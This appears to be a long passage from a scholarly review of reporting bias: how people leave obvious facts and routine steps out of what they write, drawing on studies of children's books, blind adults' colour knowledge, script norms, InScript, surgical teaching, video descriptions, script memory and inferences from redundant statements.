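Some kinds of text state simple facts more often than others. Romero and Razniewski took 4,245 such facts, for example that alligators are green, and searched for them in 496 books for children aged one to six and in a sample of general web text. The books stated one of these facts about once every 33 sentences, and the web text about once every 100. Per word, the books stated them five times as often. A set of books for readers of about 12 to 14 had almost the same rate as the web text.

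We would expect this pattern if writers leave out what their readers know, since a three-year-old may not know what colour an alligator is. But picture books are also full of animals, and a book about an alligator has more opportunities to call it green. Romero and Razniewski did not separate these two effects.

### News coverage and official records

More recent studies have compared news coverage with official records, which supply the real-world figures that most of the 2013 counts lack. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared causes of death in the United States with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Homicides and drug overdoses had a far larger share of coverage than of deaths, while heart disease and cancer had a smaller one (FlowingData, *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from*, 2025). In a note on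 the method under the same title, Acisu (2025) reports that nobody on the project expected coverage to match deaths. News is supposed to be about what is new, so these figures are weak evidence of how people describe their own days.

*How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026), a study of landslides in German news, reports that about 46 percent of the landslides in the news were in the Global North. The share was 14 percent in one outside source on where landslides occur and 24 percent in another. If the remaining landslides were all in the Global South, a rough estimate is that a landslide in the North was between 2.6 and 5.2 times as likely to make the German news as one in the South. Even with outside data, the estimate can vary by a factor of two, depending on which source is more accurate.

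Mention rates can also change over time. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) warns that a rise in reported damage from extreme weather may reflect growing public concern about the climate rather than more damage. In the model, doubling *m* changes the word count as much as doubling *f*.

### What blind people believe about the colours of animals

People blind from birth can learn the colours of animals only from other people's words, directly or by inference. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) had 20 such adults and 20 sighted adults sort name cards for 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants consistently grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, but blind participants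 showed no such groupings.

Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people learn what animals look like by remembering descriptions. If they did, they should know most about the features that are easiest to put into words. Colour was by far the easiest. Sighted people labelled their colour groups in a word or two and mostly chose the same words, whereas their labels for shapes were long and varied. Yet blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour.

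Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red. The mistakes fit this account. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55 percent said that sharks have scales, as most fish do. (Sharks do in fact have tiny scales, which only 20 percent of the sighted participants mentioned.)

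The argument assumes that people often mention what is easy to describe. Kim and colleagues considered the possibility that people seldom talk about the colours of animals, but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) soon provided some in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one, and only a quarter of all colour mentions were of the typical colour. Elephants, for example, were described as white more often than grey. Blind people could therefore be learning from descriptions after all, but getting poor information.

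Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Language, but not co-occurrence statistics, is useful for learning animal appearance* that many of these phrases are names and idioms, such as the Pink Panther, the Red Lion Hotel and black sheep. Someone who learned by counting words would get the colours badly wrong, but the blind participants were more likely to name an animal's typical colour than an atypical one. Also, a listener who hears "this crow is white" may well conclude that most crows are not.

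Both sides seem partly right. Ostarek and colleagues showed that a feature can be easy to describe and still get few accurate descriptions, which removes the main argument against learning from descriptions. Kim and colleagues showed that blind people do not simply tally words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites this exchange as a case of reporting bias affecting what people learn, which is plausible but not established. Word counts do mislead some systems that learn from text. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), language models exaggerated reporting bias about colours, although Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that much larger models overcame some of it.

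Blind people learn a great deal about colour from language in other ways. Many of them share sighted people's sense that red is hot and blue is cold, and van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (*How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, 2021) found these associations in the statistics of text. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 2025) asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. Individual blind participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. One blind participant, asked about a fairy tale book, explained that such books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention.

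People can't always infer an object's colour from its purpose. Driving children to school doesn't require yellow paint, yet most blind people agree that school buses are yellow. Hauptman and colleagues note that blind people can only have learned this as a stated fact. So people must state some obvious facts about colour, even though almost everyone they talk to can see.

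## Which steps do people leave out when they describe a routine?

Counts of how often texts mention murders and hugs show which events people like to write about. To find out which parts of a single activity people skip, researchers need many descriptions of that activity, and preferably an independent record of what happened. Psychologists and computational linguists have been collecting such descriptions since the 1970s, but independent records are much rarer, so most of the evidence comes from comparing descriptions with one another.

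### Lists written on request

In 1979, Bower and colleagues tabulated how many of their Stanford students named each action when listing the steps of a routine activity. They called these tables script norms, using "norm" in its statistical sense. Each of the 161 students covered one activity: grocery shopping (37 students), getting up and leaving for school (35), eating at a fancy restaurant (33), attending a lecture (32) or visiting a doctor (24). The lecture sheet told students to start with arriving and end with leaving, so the first and last items came from the instructions.

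The totals average 22 actions per student for each of the five activities. Getting up and eating out are unlikely to have the same number of steps, so the instruction to list about 20 actions probably determined how long the lists were. A student who could think of 40 actions would have had to leave out about half of them.

Bower and colleagues split each group of students in half and compared how often each half named each action. The correlations ranged from 0.80 for the doctor visit to 0.88 for the restaurant visit. People with a similar background therefore tend to leave out the same steps, which limits how much a script learner can gain from more lists by the same kind of person.

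The published tables include every action that at least a quarter of the students named, which comes to between 22 and 25 actions per activity. For the restaurant, the most frequently named actions were sitting down, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Bower and colleagues report that 55 to 75 percent of students named the actions in this top group, depending on the activity, so many lists left out even ordering or paying. In a pilot study, people rated the most frequently named actions as the most important.

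Experts also leave out steps when they write a script from their own knowledge. The restaurant script that Schank and Abelson wrote themselves omits putting a napkin on one's lap, drinking water, talking and getting the coats, all of which many students in the restaurant table named. Its 24 actions do include the waitress taking the order to the cook, the cook preparing the food and the waitress writing the bill. Fewer than 25 percent of the students named each of these, probably because the students described what customers do and see.

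All these lists are fairly coarse. The students wrote that someone ate soup, not that he dipped a spoon in the bowl, lifted it and blew on it, even though the researchers had asked for details that would normally be boring. Bower and colleagues attribute this to Grice's principle that people should be informative without being redundant. The number of missing steps therefore depends on how finely one divides the activity.

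Later researchers made similar requests to people online. OMICS gathered lists of steps for household tasks to give indoor robots some common sense, and Regneri and colleagues collected their 493 lists on Mechanical Turk. Modi and Titov (2014), in *Learning Semantic Script Knowledge with Event Embeddings*, combined the two sources to get about 30 lists per scenario. They print one for making coffee, in which the writer goes to the coffee maker, fills it with water, puts the filter in the holder, puts coffee in the filter, puts the holder in the machine and turns it on. The list ends there and doesn't mention measuring the coffee, waiting for it or switching the machine off.

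Modi and Titov give going to the coffee machine as an example of an optional event, because a list may not mention it. But people have to go to the machine to fill it, so the step is optional only in the description. A script learner cannot tell from the lists alone whether people skipped a step or just didn't mention it. If 40 percent of the lists mentioned adding milk, that might be because 40 percent of people take milk, but practically everyone would go to the machine even if only 40 percent of the lists mentioned it.

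DeScript, from a research group at Saarland University, applies the same method to 40 scenarios. For ten of them, the group took 50 lists per scenario and sorted the phrases by hand according to the event they describe. The group used the same ten scenarios for InScript, for which people wrote stories instead of lists.

### InScript and the seat belt

For *InScript*, Modi, Anikina and colleagues (2017) paid 190 crowd workers in the United States 50 cents per story to write about ten scenarios: riding a bus, baking a cake, taking a bath, shopping for groceries, flying, getting a haircut, borrowing a library book, taking a train, repairing a bicycle tire and planting a tree. Each story had to describe a real experience in at least 150 words, as if for a child. Modi and colleagues collected 100 stories per scenario and kept 910, which averaged 217 words. Students then labelled the verbs in every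 story using a list of event types for each scenario, which Modi and colleagues call a template.

In the flight stories, the clearest case of an unstated step is unfastening the seat belt. More than a third of the writers mentioned fastening their seat belts and none mentioned unfastening them, although passengers do both equally often. Given 86 stories, the mention rate for unfastening is very likely below 3.5 percent, at most about a tenth of the rate for fastening.

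This difference is too large to be due to chance. People probably leave out unfastening the seat belt because "I got off the plane" already implies it, whereas nothing else in the story implies that anyone fastened the belt. The cabin crew also ask passengers to buckle up, which makes fastening the belt more memorable, and some stories may end before the plane lands. Writing for an imaginary child did not lead anyone to mention unfastening the belt.

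Modi and colleagues gave the flight template a label for fastening the belt but none for unfastening it. They explain that a template should contain only the steps that are prominent in people's minds, not every step that is logically necessary. This is reasonable for a study of how script knowledge affects the way people write and understand stories, but anyone who treats the template as a record of what passengers do will miss the unfastening step.

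The templates contain 19.2 event types on average, from 14 for planting a tree to 29 for a flight. Stories contain 10.1 on average, ranging from 1 to 23. At face value, a typical story covers about 53 percent of its template.

The two averages may not count the same things, however. Annotators also had general labels for verbs that matched nothing on the template, including one for rare events and one for verbs unrelated to the scenario. The 19.2 average excludes these labels, but Modi and colleagues do not say whether the 10.1 average does. The 10.1 average cannot cover every verb, since a story has about 32 verbs and only 15.9 event annotations on average. But if it includes even one or two general labels, a typical story covers less than half of its template.

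Even a reliable figure of 53 percent would not measure how much people leave out, because it could be too high or too low. Some of the missing events never happened. The bath template includes adding bubble bath and relaxing, and plenty of people take baths without doing either. But a template has no label for a step that nobody mentioned, so unfastening the seat belt does not count as missing from any story. If a bath has 40 steps and the template lists 20 of them, a writer who mentions ten of those has covered half of the template but only a quarter of the bath.

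The writing task also seems to limit how much people include. The flight template has about twice as many event types as the tree-planting template, but the flight stories are only about 25 percent longer (251 words compared with 202). All the writers had the same minimum length and pay. Flight stories mention more events than other stories, but probably not twice as many, in which case stories about longer activities leave out a larger share of the steps.

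### How cut-offs remove steps a second time

For most scenarios, one of the researchers drafted the template after reading some of the stories. For the others, the group started from templates that colleagues had made for a psychology experiment. They tested each template on five randomly chosen stories and revised it. The annotators then flagged 941 verbs that seemed to describe part of the activity but had no label. Modi and colleagues added a new event label only if they expected it to apply in at least five stories. They also moved existing labels that fell below this minimum into the general category for other events.

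A step therefore gets into a template only if somebody mentions it and enough other people do too. Suppose everyone who describes an activity performed a certain step, and each person decides independently whether to mention it. The table shows the chance that the step meets the cut-off in InScript, which has an average of 91 stories per scenario, and in the 1979 restaurant table, where the cut-off of a quarter of the students means at least nine of 33.

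| Mention rate | Appears in at least 5 of 91 stories | Appears in at least 9 of 33 lists |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |
| 20% | over 99% | 20% |

InScript's rule removes most steps with a mention rate much below 5 percent, and the 1979 rule removes most of those below 20 percent. Both remove some steps that happen every time but are rarely mentioned. Someone who sees only the finished template cannot tell whether one writer in fifty mentioned a missing step, nobody mentioned it, or it never happens.

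Only one of the 94 bath stories mentioned letting fresh air into the bathroom afterwards, so Modi and colleagues dropped the label for it. That count could mean that only one bather aired the room, or that most did and only one thought it worth mentioning. The counts for the menu and the missing dish were likewise consistent with very different restaurants.

Annotators exclude other steps by judging that they aren't part of the script. Modi and colleagues give the example of a writer who went into the bathroom and shut the door, which they class as related to taking a bath but not part of the script. Many people who live with others would count shutting the door as part of the routine. Such decisions are difficult, and when four annotators labelled the same 30 stories, their agreement on events was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed somewhat better on verbs that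 all of them considered part of the script.

Without a cut-off, a template would fill up with individual habits and with labels too narrow to be useful. Modi and colleagues partly made up for the events lost to the cut-off by adding events from the DeScript lists that were missing from the templates. This helps with steps that people list but don't narrate, though not with steps they leave out of both.

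Modi and colleagues report that at most 5 percent of the event labels fall in the category for other events, so the templates cover the great majority of what the writers mentioned. This is good evidence that the templates fit the stories, which is expected because the researchers built them largely from the same stories. However, it does not show that the templates fit what people do when they take a bath.

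### Surgeons who taught from memory

To measure how much a person leaves out, a researcher needs a list of steps from another source. Medical educators have made such lists using cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for studying how experts work. These methods aim to capture the decisions and analyses that nobody can observe directly, according to *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*. Typically, an interviewer questions several experts in detail about the same task and combines their answers into one list, which other experts then check.

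Sullivan, Clark and colleagues tested this approach on surgeons in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). In 2010, they filmed three experts at the University of Southern California teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. They interviewed three other surgeons, used cognitive task analysis to create a reference list of 46 steps, and compared transcripts of the lessons with the list.

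| Kind of step | Steps on the reference list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

Altogether, the experts omitted about 60 percent of the list. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just saying that it had to be done, for only 13 percent of the 27 actions.

This result is especially useful because it comes from teaching. Teachers have good reason to tell learners what they don't know, and a surgery lesson doesn't need to be entertaining, so shared knowledge and dullness should be weaker reasons to omit steps than they are in a conversation or a diary. Sullivan and colleagues think experts omit steps unintentionally because their knowledge has become automatic, which matches the earlier explanation that practised people stop noticing what they do.

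Two other explanations may account for part of the result. Learners on a surgery course already know a lot of medicine, so a teacher could reasonably skip some of the clinical background. And because Sullivan and colleagues worked from transcripts, any step that a teacher demonstrated while saying "like this" would count as omitted. This particularly affects the 13 percent figure, since showing how to make an incision is often easier than describing it.

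The reference list also comes from interviews rather than films of operations, so it cannot include a step that all three of the other surgeons overlooked, and it may include some that a particular teacher does not use. The sample is very small. The figure for decisions comes from three experts and five decisions, and the experts missed eleven of the fifteen opportunities. If they had mentioned three more, the share omitted would have been about the same as for actions. The overall omission rate is therefore much more convincing than the ranking of the three kinds of step.

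In their own cognitive task analysis interviews later, the three teachers described 20 of the 46 steps (44 percent) when they talked freely and 31 (66 percent) once the interviewer prompted them.

*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, an article on training staff to revive newborn babies, reports that surgical experts described 22 percent more steps when prompted by cognitive task analysis. This appears to be the same result, but 22 is the difference in percentage points. The number of steps the experts described rose from 20 to 31, an increase of 55 percent. The article also says that medical experts typically leave out about 70 percent of the critical decisions when they describe a procedure to novices, which is close to what Sullivan and colleagues found.

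### One cooking video at three lengths

Films are the best record of what people did in any of these studies. *Coherent Multi-Sentence Video Description with Variable Level of Detail* (Senina, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2014) used 127 videos of people preparing 26 dishes, most of them simple, such as a carrot. Crowd workers wrote about 2,600 sets of three descriptions, or roughly 20 sets per video. Each set described a video in up to 15 sentences, in three to five sentences, and in a single sentence.

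The describers were watching somebody else cook, so automatic skill is unlikely to explain what they left out. They could see every action and had to choose which ones to mention. The most frequent verbs changed as the descriptions got shorter.

| Length | Ten most frequent verbs, in order |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 sentences | cut, take, put, place, get, wash, remove, rinse, slice, throw |
| Three to five sentences | cut, take, put, get, slice, peel, place, wash, enter, walk |
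| One sentence | cut, slice, peel, chop, enter, prepare, cook, dice, make, walk |

"Remove", "rinse" and "throw" are in the top ten verbs only for the longest descriptions. They probably refer mostly to cleaning food and getting rid of waste. Verbs for fetching things and putting them somewhere, such as "take" and "put", stay in the top ten until descriptions shrink to one sentence. People then switch to verbs like "prepare" and "make", which cover many actions at once. Cutting stays at the top at every length.

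Knives, bowls, stoves and other equipment also appeared less often in the shorter descriptions and almost disappeared from the single sentences. So did water, salt and spice, which were frequent in the detailed descriptions. The single sentences concentrated on the main ingredient. People seem to keep what distinguishes a dish from others and drop what most dishes have in common.

Senina and colleagues turned this observation into a formula for a program that writes short descriptions. The program scores each action or object for the dish it believes is on the screen:

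score = (frequency in this dish ÷ frequency of the most common item in this dish) × log(number of dishes ÷ number of dishes in which it occurs)

With 26 dishes, an action that occurs in all of them scores zero, however often it occurs, because the logarithm of 26 ÷ 26 is zero. For an action found in only one dish, the natural logarithm is about 3.3. If every cook in the films takes out a knife, that action scores zero, and its score does not help the program select that part of the video. The formula is a simple model of reporting bias, since summaries written this way would include many details specific to one dish, such as how to prepare a pineapple, but little of what people always do in kitchens.

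We cannot tell from this study what share of the actions people left out. Senina and colleagues counted a category as present if a description contained at least one word from it, and they treated every verb as an activity. So the finding that almost all descriptions mention an activity means little more than that almost all contain a verb. This method also cannot establish their conclusion that detailed descriptions mention all the fine-grained activities and objects. To check that, someone would have to list the actions in the films and look for each one in the descriptions.

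### Which kinds of step go missing

The seat belt example suggests that people tend to leave out a step that reverses an earlier one. We can roughly check this with the 1979 tables, which include several actions that a later action undoes. We can sort the actions into three bands: those in the top group, those that at least a quarter of the students named, and those that fewer than a quarter named.

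| Result | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|
| The first action is in a higher band | sitting down and standing up (lecture, restaurant, doctor); taking out a notebook and closing it (lecture); putting a napkin on one's lap and taking it off (restaurant); opening the door and closing it (restaurant); getting a cart and returning it (grocery store); taking out a shopping list and putting it away (grocery store) |
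| Both are in the same band | undressing and getting dressed (doctor); settling one's belongings and gathering them up (lecture) |
| The reversal is in a higher band | taking off coats and getting them back (restaurant) |

The first action is ahead in eight of the eleven pairs, and the reversal is ahead in one. This is suggestive, but other people might choose different pairs, and some of the reversals may not have happened, for example if a store employee took the cart back. The template for taking a bath includes both halves of several pairs, such as turning the water on and off, closing and opening the drain, and undressing and getting dressed.

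People may leave out a step that undoes an earlier one mainly when a later action implies it. For example, leaving a restaurant implies standing up, whereas a person can leave a bathroom without draining the tub. Getting dressed after seeing the doctor is an exception, since at least a quarter of the students mentioned it even though going home almost always implies it. So far, researchers have properly measured this kind of omission for only one pair of actions, fastening and unfastening a seat belt.

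The evidence on whether people leave out decisions is a measurement from three surgeons and some indirect findings from everyday life. In Schank and Abelson's restaurant script, the customer decides on the food between looking at the menu and signalling the waitress. Looking at the menu and ordering were among the actions the students named most often, but fewer than a quarter named the decision. Here, too, the next step implies the missing one, because a customer who orders has decided. Students did often mention comparing prices in the grocery store, a part of deciding that other shoppers can see. People plausibly leave out decisions in everyday routines more often than visible actions, but the evidence is thin.

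Monitoring means checking that things are going as they should, for example by glancing at the departures board or looking to see if the pan is hot. These studies do not show that people tend to leave it out, even though they do it constantly and with little thought, and some of the evidence points the other way. Checking the time was in the top group for the lecture, and watching the cashier ring up the groceries was in the top group for grocery shopping. The bath template has a label for checking the temperature of the water. In all these cases, monitoring is either the only thing to do or matters a good deal, so people may still omit most other monitoring. It would be hard to count, because someone frying an egg might look at the pan thirty times, and it is not clear whether that is one step or thirty.

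The claim that people leave out movement between places has the weakest support. Modi and Titov's coffee machine example involves a walk that a writer may omit, but they do not report how many writers did. The students in 1979 often named going to the table, the bathroom, the kitchen, the first aisle and the checkout. In the cooking descriptions, "enter" and "walk" are among the ten most frequent verbs only in the two shorter versions. People may not mention movement more when they write less, since these verbs could have moved up the ranking because others dropped out. But the ranking does suggest that mentioning arrival in the kitchen helps set the scene. People probably do leave out most trips between the fridge and the sink, which don't set the scene and are already implied by sentences like "she washed the cucumber". The 127 films could be used to check this.

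## Do readers put the missing steps back?

None of the people who described a flight for InScript mentioned unfastening a seat belt, but any reader would assume they did. Readers who know an activity can supply much of what a description leaves out, so omissions that make a script learner fail cause people little trouble. Psychologists tested this in the late 1970s and early 1980s with short stories about routines. More recently, researchers have studied the opposite case, in which a speaker states a step so obvious that people normally skip it.

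### Reading across a gap

Bower and colleagues measured how skipping steps in a story affects reading time. Fifty-four Stanford students read stories on a screen one sentence at a time, pressing a button when they had understood each sentence. Just before a test sentence, the story gave the step one, two or three places earlier in the script. The students took 2.60 seconds to read the test sentence when the story had skipped no steps, 2.73 seconds when it had skipped one and 2.68 seconds when it had skipped two.

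A gap slowed reading by about a tenth of a second, and the longer gap slowed it no more than the short one. The difference for two skipped steps was small enough to be due to chance. Fast reading doesn't prove that the students filled in the missing steps. They may not have noticed the gap, so memory tests give better evidence.

### Remembering steps that were not in the story

For these tests, Bower and colleagues wrote stories of about eight lines. Each followed a script of about 20 actions and left out roughly 12 of them. Some stories, such as visits to a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor, shared a script. In one experiment, 18 students in Sacramento read 18 stories, spent 20 minutes on another task and then wrote down each story as accurately as they could. In another, 45 Stanford students read the stories and, half an hour later, rated how sure they were that they had read particular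 sentences, from 1 (very sure they had not) to 7 (very sure they had).

| Stories read from the same script | Stated actions recalled per story | Unstated script actions recalled per story | Unstated actions as a share of all recall | Rating of stated actions | Rating of unstated script actions | Rating of false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.03 | 0.80 | 19% | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
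| Two | 2.27 | 1.26 | 31% | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 2.56 | 1.16 | 28% | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

Even with one story per script, about a fifth of what the students recalled was steps from the script that the story had left out. In the rating test they were unsure about missing steps, rating them close to the middle of the scale on average, but they confidently rejected false sentences, which typically paired an action with the wrong person or place.

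The students did not rebuild the whole routine, however. They recalled about 38 percent of the eight stated actions and only about 7 percent of the twelve or so missing ones. The instructions asked for accuracy, which probably kept many students from writing down steps they could easily have supplied. Students also compressed what they had read, so one might write that somebody heated some water when the story said she took out a pot, filled it and put it on the stove.

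Reading a second story from the same script made the errors more common. Some of the increase may come from students confusing the stories, such as reading that John checked in with the doctor's receptionist and then believing that Bill did the same at the dentist's. But ratings also rose for actions that none of the stories stated, from 3.49 to 4.75. They rose from 2.73 to 4.73 for pairs of actions that shared little except their function, such as a nurse checking blood pressure and a hygienist taking x-rays. Bower and colleagues sorted the sentences into these types only after collecting the data, and they had few observations for some types, so the exact figures are uncertain.

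Readers also move out-of-order steps back toward their usual place. Twelve students studied lists of 12 actions in which four were out of order. They later put 50 percent of the correctly placed actions where they had seen them, but only 18 percent of the misplaced ones. They moved the misplaced actions about halfway back to their normal positions. An earlier attempt that scrambled all 12 actions had found no such shift, because students remembered that the order was "all mixed up" and so produced another mixed-up order.

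People who hear a story also confuse stated actions with implied ones. Gibbs and Tenney (1980), in *The concept of scripts in understanding stories*, played people stories about activities such as taking a shower. Some versions stated actions that the activity implies, such as getting undressed, and others left them out. All of them included details that can't be inferred from a script, such as the temperature of the water. Immediately afterwards, listeners were better at noticing a change in such a detail than the addition or removal of an implied action. After a delay, they accepted sentences with an implied action added or removed, and found them as familiar as the sentences they had heard.

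### Pointers, tags and partial copies

Schank and Abelson had suggested an explanation for this kind of error that psychologists call the script pointer plus tag hypothesis. On this account, memory holds a pointer to the whole script, which records that this was a normal restaurant visit, plus a tag for each action that isn't typical of it. A typical action leaves no separate record, even if the story states it. People should then remember whether a diner put a pen in his pocket, but not whether the story mentioned that he ordered.

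In two experiments, Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, found that people were better at telling stated from unstated actions when the actions were atypical, and could not do it at all when they were very typical. Typicality made no reliable difference to how often people recognised an action that the passage had stated, but it made them more likely to claim that they had read an action when they had not.

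Bower and colleagues preferred a "partial copy" model, in which every stated action, typical or not, leaves its own memory trace that fades with time. Reading the story also activates the reader's general script, strongly for the steps the story states and weakly for the others. A reader who finds no trace of a sentence checks how active the matching step is and, if it is active enough, decides that she probably read the sentence.

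In both accounts, the missing steps come from the reader's script. The accounts differ on typical steps that the story does state, which leave a trace of their own only in the partial copy model. The ratings in the table fit that model, because after half an hour students were still much surer about stated actions than about missing ones. The effect of reading a second story also fits it, because activation from the doctor and dentist stories adds up in the same general script. In the other account, a pointer and tags for the dentist story should have no effect on what people remember about the doctor story.

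Graesser and colleagues' finding about very typical actions fits the pointer plus tag hypothesis better. So does another experiment by Bower and colleagues, in which people remembered deviations that affected a character's goal better than they remembered routine actions. The two teams' results may differ because of their materials. Bower and colleagues' scripts included actions that are far from certain to happen, such as looking at the posters on a dentist's wall, and readers might store some of these as details. Every stated step probably leaves a trace in memory, but for the most typical steps the trace is so weak that people soon cannot distinguish it from their own inference.

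The same thing happens with events that people have seen for themselves. In *Script processing in a natural situation*, Nakamura, Graesser and colleagues (1985) tested 40 students who thought they were attending an ordinary class. Half the students watched a 15-minute lecture in which the lecturer did five things typical of lectures, such as pointing to the blackboard, and five irrelevant to them, such as bending a coffee stirrer. The other half saw a lecture with a different five of each kind. While the students were out of the room, an assistant removed the evidence, for example by wiping the board. The students then took a surprise test.

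The students said that the lecturer had done 66 percent of the typical actions he had performed and 62 percent of the typical actions he had not. For irrelevant actions, the figures were 56 and 23 percent. Some steps in a description written from memory may therefore come from the writer's script, so a mention is weaker evidence that a step happened on that occasion than it seems. Age doesn't seem to change this pattern. Light and Anderson (1983), in *Memory for scripts in young and older adults*, found that older adults remembered less than young ones, but that typicality affected both groups in similar ways.

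### When somebody states the obvious

If readers fill in the obvious steps, stating one seems to tell them nothing new. In *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) tested how readers interpret such statements. In one of their 24 stories, John comes home from the grocery store, and his roommate Susan tells another roommate, "John just came back from the grocery store. He paid the cashier!" Readers then used a slider from "never" to "always" to rate how often they thought John usually pays the cashier. Other readers answered the same question about a version without Susan's remark.

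Kravtchenko and Demberg ran three experiments, each with 700 people, that differed only in how the speaker phrased the remark. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), for the obvious steps in all 24 stories.

| Wording | Rating without the remark | Rating with the remark | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
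| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

An atypicality inference occurs when a listener hears an obvious step mentioned and concludes that the step is unusual for the person described. The average of 72 means only that readers became less sure that John usually pays, not that they thought he habitually steals. The plain statement also had a reliable effect, but a significantly smaller one.

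The more certain a step had seemed beforehand, the more mentioning it tended to lower the rating. When the story began by explaining that John is usually broke and often doesn't pay, readers rated his paying at about 48, and the remark barely changed that. When Susan said that he got some apples, which shoppers may or may not do, ratings stayed about the same or rose by a few points, so an exclamation mark doesn't lower ratings by itself.

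Some invented numbers show why the inference is reasonable. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 shoppers always pay, and the other 100 pay only half the time. A friend mentions it one time in a hundred when a reliable shopper pays, and six times in ten when an unreliable one does. If everyone goes shopping once, there will be 99 remarks about reliable shoppers and 30 about unreliable ones. A listener who hears that somebody paid should therefore raise the probability that this person is unreliable from 1 percent to about 23 percent (30 of 129). The remark is evidence about John because friends mention an unreliable shopper's payment far more often than a reliable one's.

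This reasoning doesn't explain why the wording matters, since "He paid the cashier" has the same literal meaning with or without an exclamation mark. Kravtchenko and Demberg suggest that readers look for a hidden point only when the speaker seems to be making one. A plain statement might be a stray thought, or the start of something more interesting, such as John noticing that the cashier was a classmate.

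They also used only steps that a person could skip. Nobody can play tennis without a racket, so telling a listener that John used one could not suggest that he usually doesn't. Many unstated steps are also unavoidable, such as unfastening a seat belt before getting off a plane, and stating them would probably sound strange.

### How reliable the inference is

A lower rating on a slider doesn't show what the reader was thinking, so Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, asked people to explain their ratings. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analyse 1,056 of these explanations from 193 people. Half show an atypicality inference, 43 percent show none, and in 7 percent the reader considered the inference and rejected it. One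 of the readers who rejected it thought that Mary, a journalist, would be too tired after her interviews to go to a restaurant just for a drink.

Half may be an overestimate. One response counted as an atypicality inference says that going to a restaurant normally involves eating, "although one could go for just a drink". The same reader gave a rating of 82 for how often Mary eats there, so they still expected her to eat usually, despite having thought of an exception.

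The rate also varied from 15 to 71 percent between stories, and people who did better on a test of visual reasoning drew the inference more often. Liu and Demberg simulated a reader that starts with the literal meaning and, when that is uninformative, searches for an explanation until it runs out of time. Simulated readers that searched for longer drew more inferences, so persistence could explain the link with the test scores, though the simulation can't show that it does.

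The most serious challenge comes from *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which used 450 sets of events, compared with the original 24, and 575 participants in the United States. In one exchange, a speaker says that Anahita thanked her boss, then stops, adds "She meant it", or adds "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Participants rated how likely Anahita is to mean it when she thanks her boss.

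With "hey, guess what", people did rate the obvious event as less typical of Anahita, but most of the language models in the study did not reproduce this result. With the plain statement, people more often rated the event as more typical. The "hey, guess what" version had a stronger effect when the inference would expose a fault, as it does here by implying that Anahita is insincere.

Chi and colleagues suggest that the longer stories in the 2022 experiments, which describe people's habits, may have prompted readers to think about what was typical. The choice of events may also matter. Chi and colleagues kept an event if at least two of three raters thought it likely, whereas Kravtchenko and Demberg's obvious steps averaged 88 out of 100 in advance ratings. Many people who thank their boss don't mean it, so reading that Anahita meant it is slightly informative. Less certain events also produced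 weaker inferences in the 2022 experiments, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Both support an inference from emphatic mentions of the obvious, but give little reason to expect one from a plain mention in ordinary prose.

### What a learner without the script gets wrong

A learner that has no script cannot restore the missing steps. The readers in the memory experiments knew before reading the story that patients check in with a receptionist, and nothing in the story would have suggested this to someone who did not know it.

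Such a learner can also misread the steps that people do mention. Without any expectations about shopping, it would treat paying the cashier just like getting apples, as something John did and may do again. It would take Susan's remark as evidence that John reliably pays, whereas the remark makes many human readers doubt that he does. The learner would still be right that shoppers in general pay. But if people write about tipping in some country mainly because hardly anyone there tips, a learner that counts mentions would wrongly add tipping to that country's restaurant script.

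People sometimes mention a typical step because the task calls for it, as when a crowd worker asked for the typical steps of shopping writes "pay the cashier". Treating every mentioned step as unusual would therefore also be a mistake. People adjust for differences in why something is mentioned. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Grodner and Sedivy tracked listeners' eyes as they followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally assume that "tall" distinguishes the cup from a short one, so they look at the right cup sooner when a short one is present. They showed no sign of doing this when the speaker kept adding needless words and mislabelling objects, and the experimenters had said that the speaker had an impairment that affects language. In a later study, the speaker's behaviour alone was enough to remove the effect.

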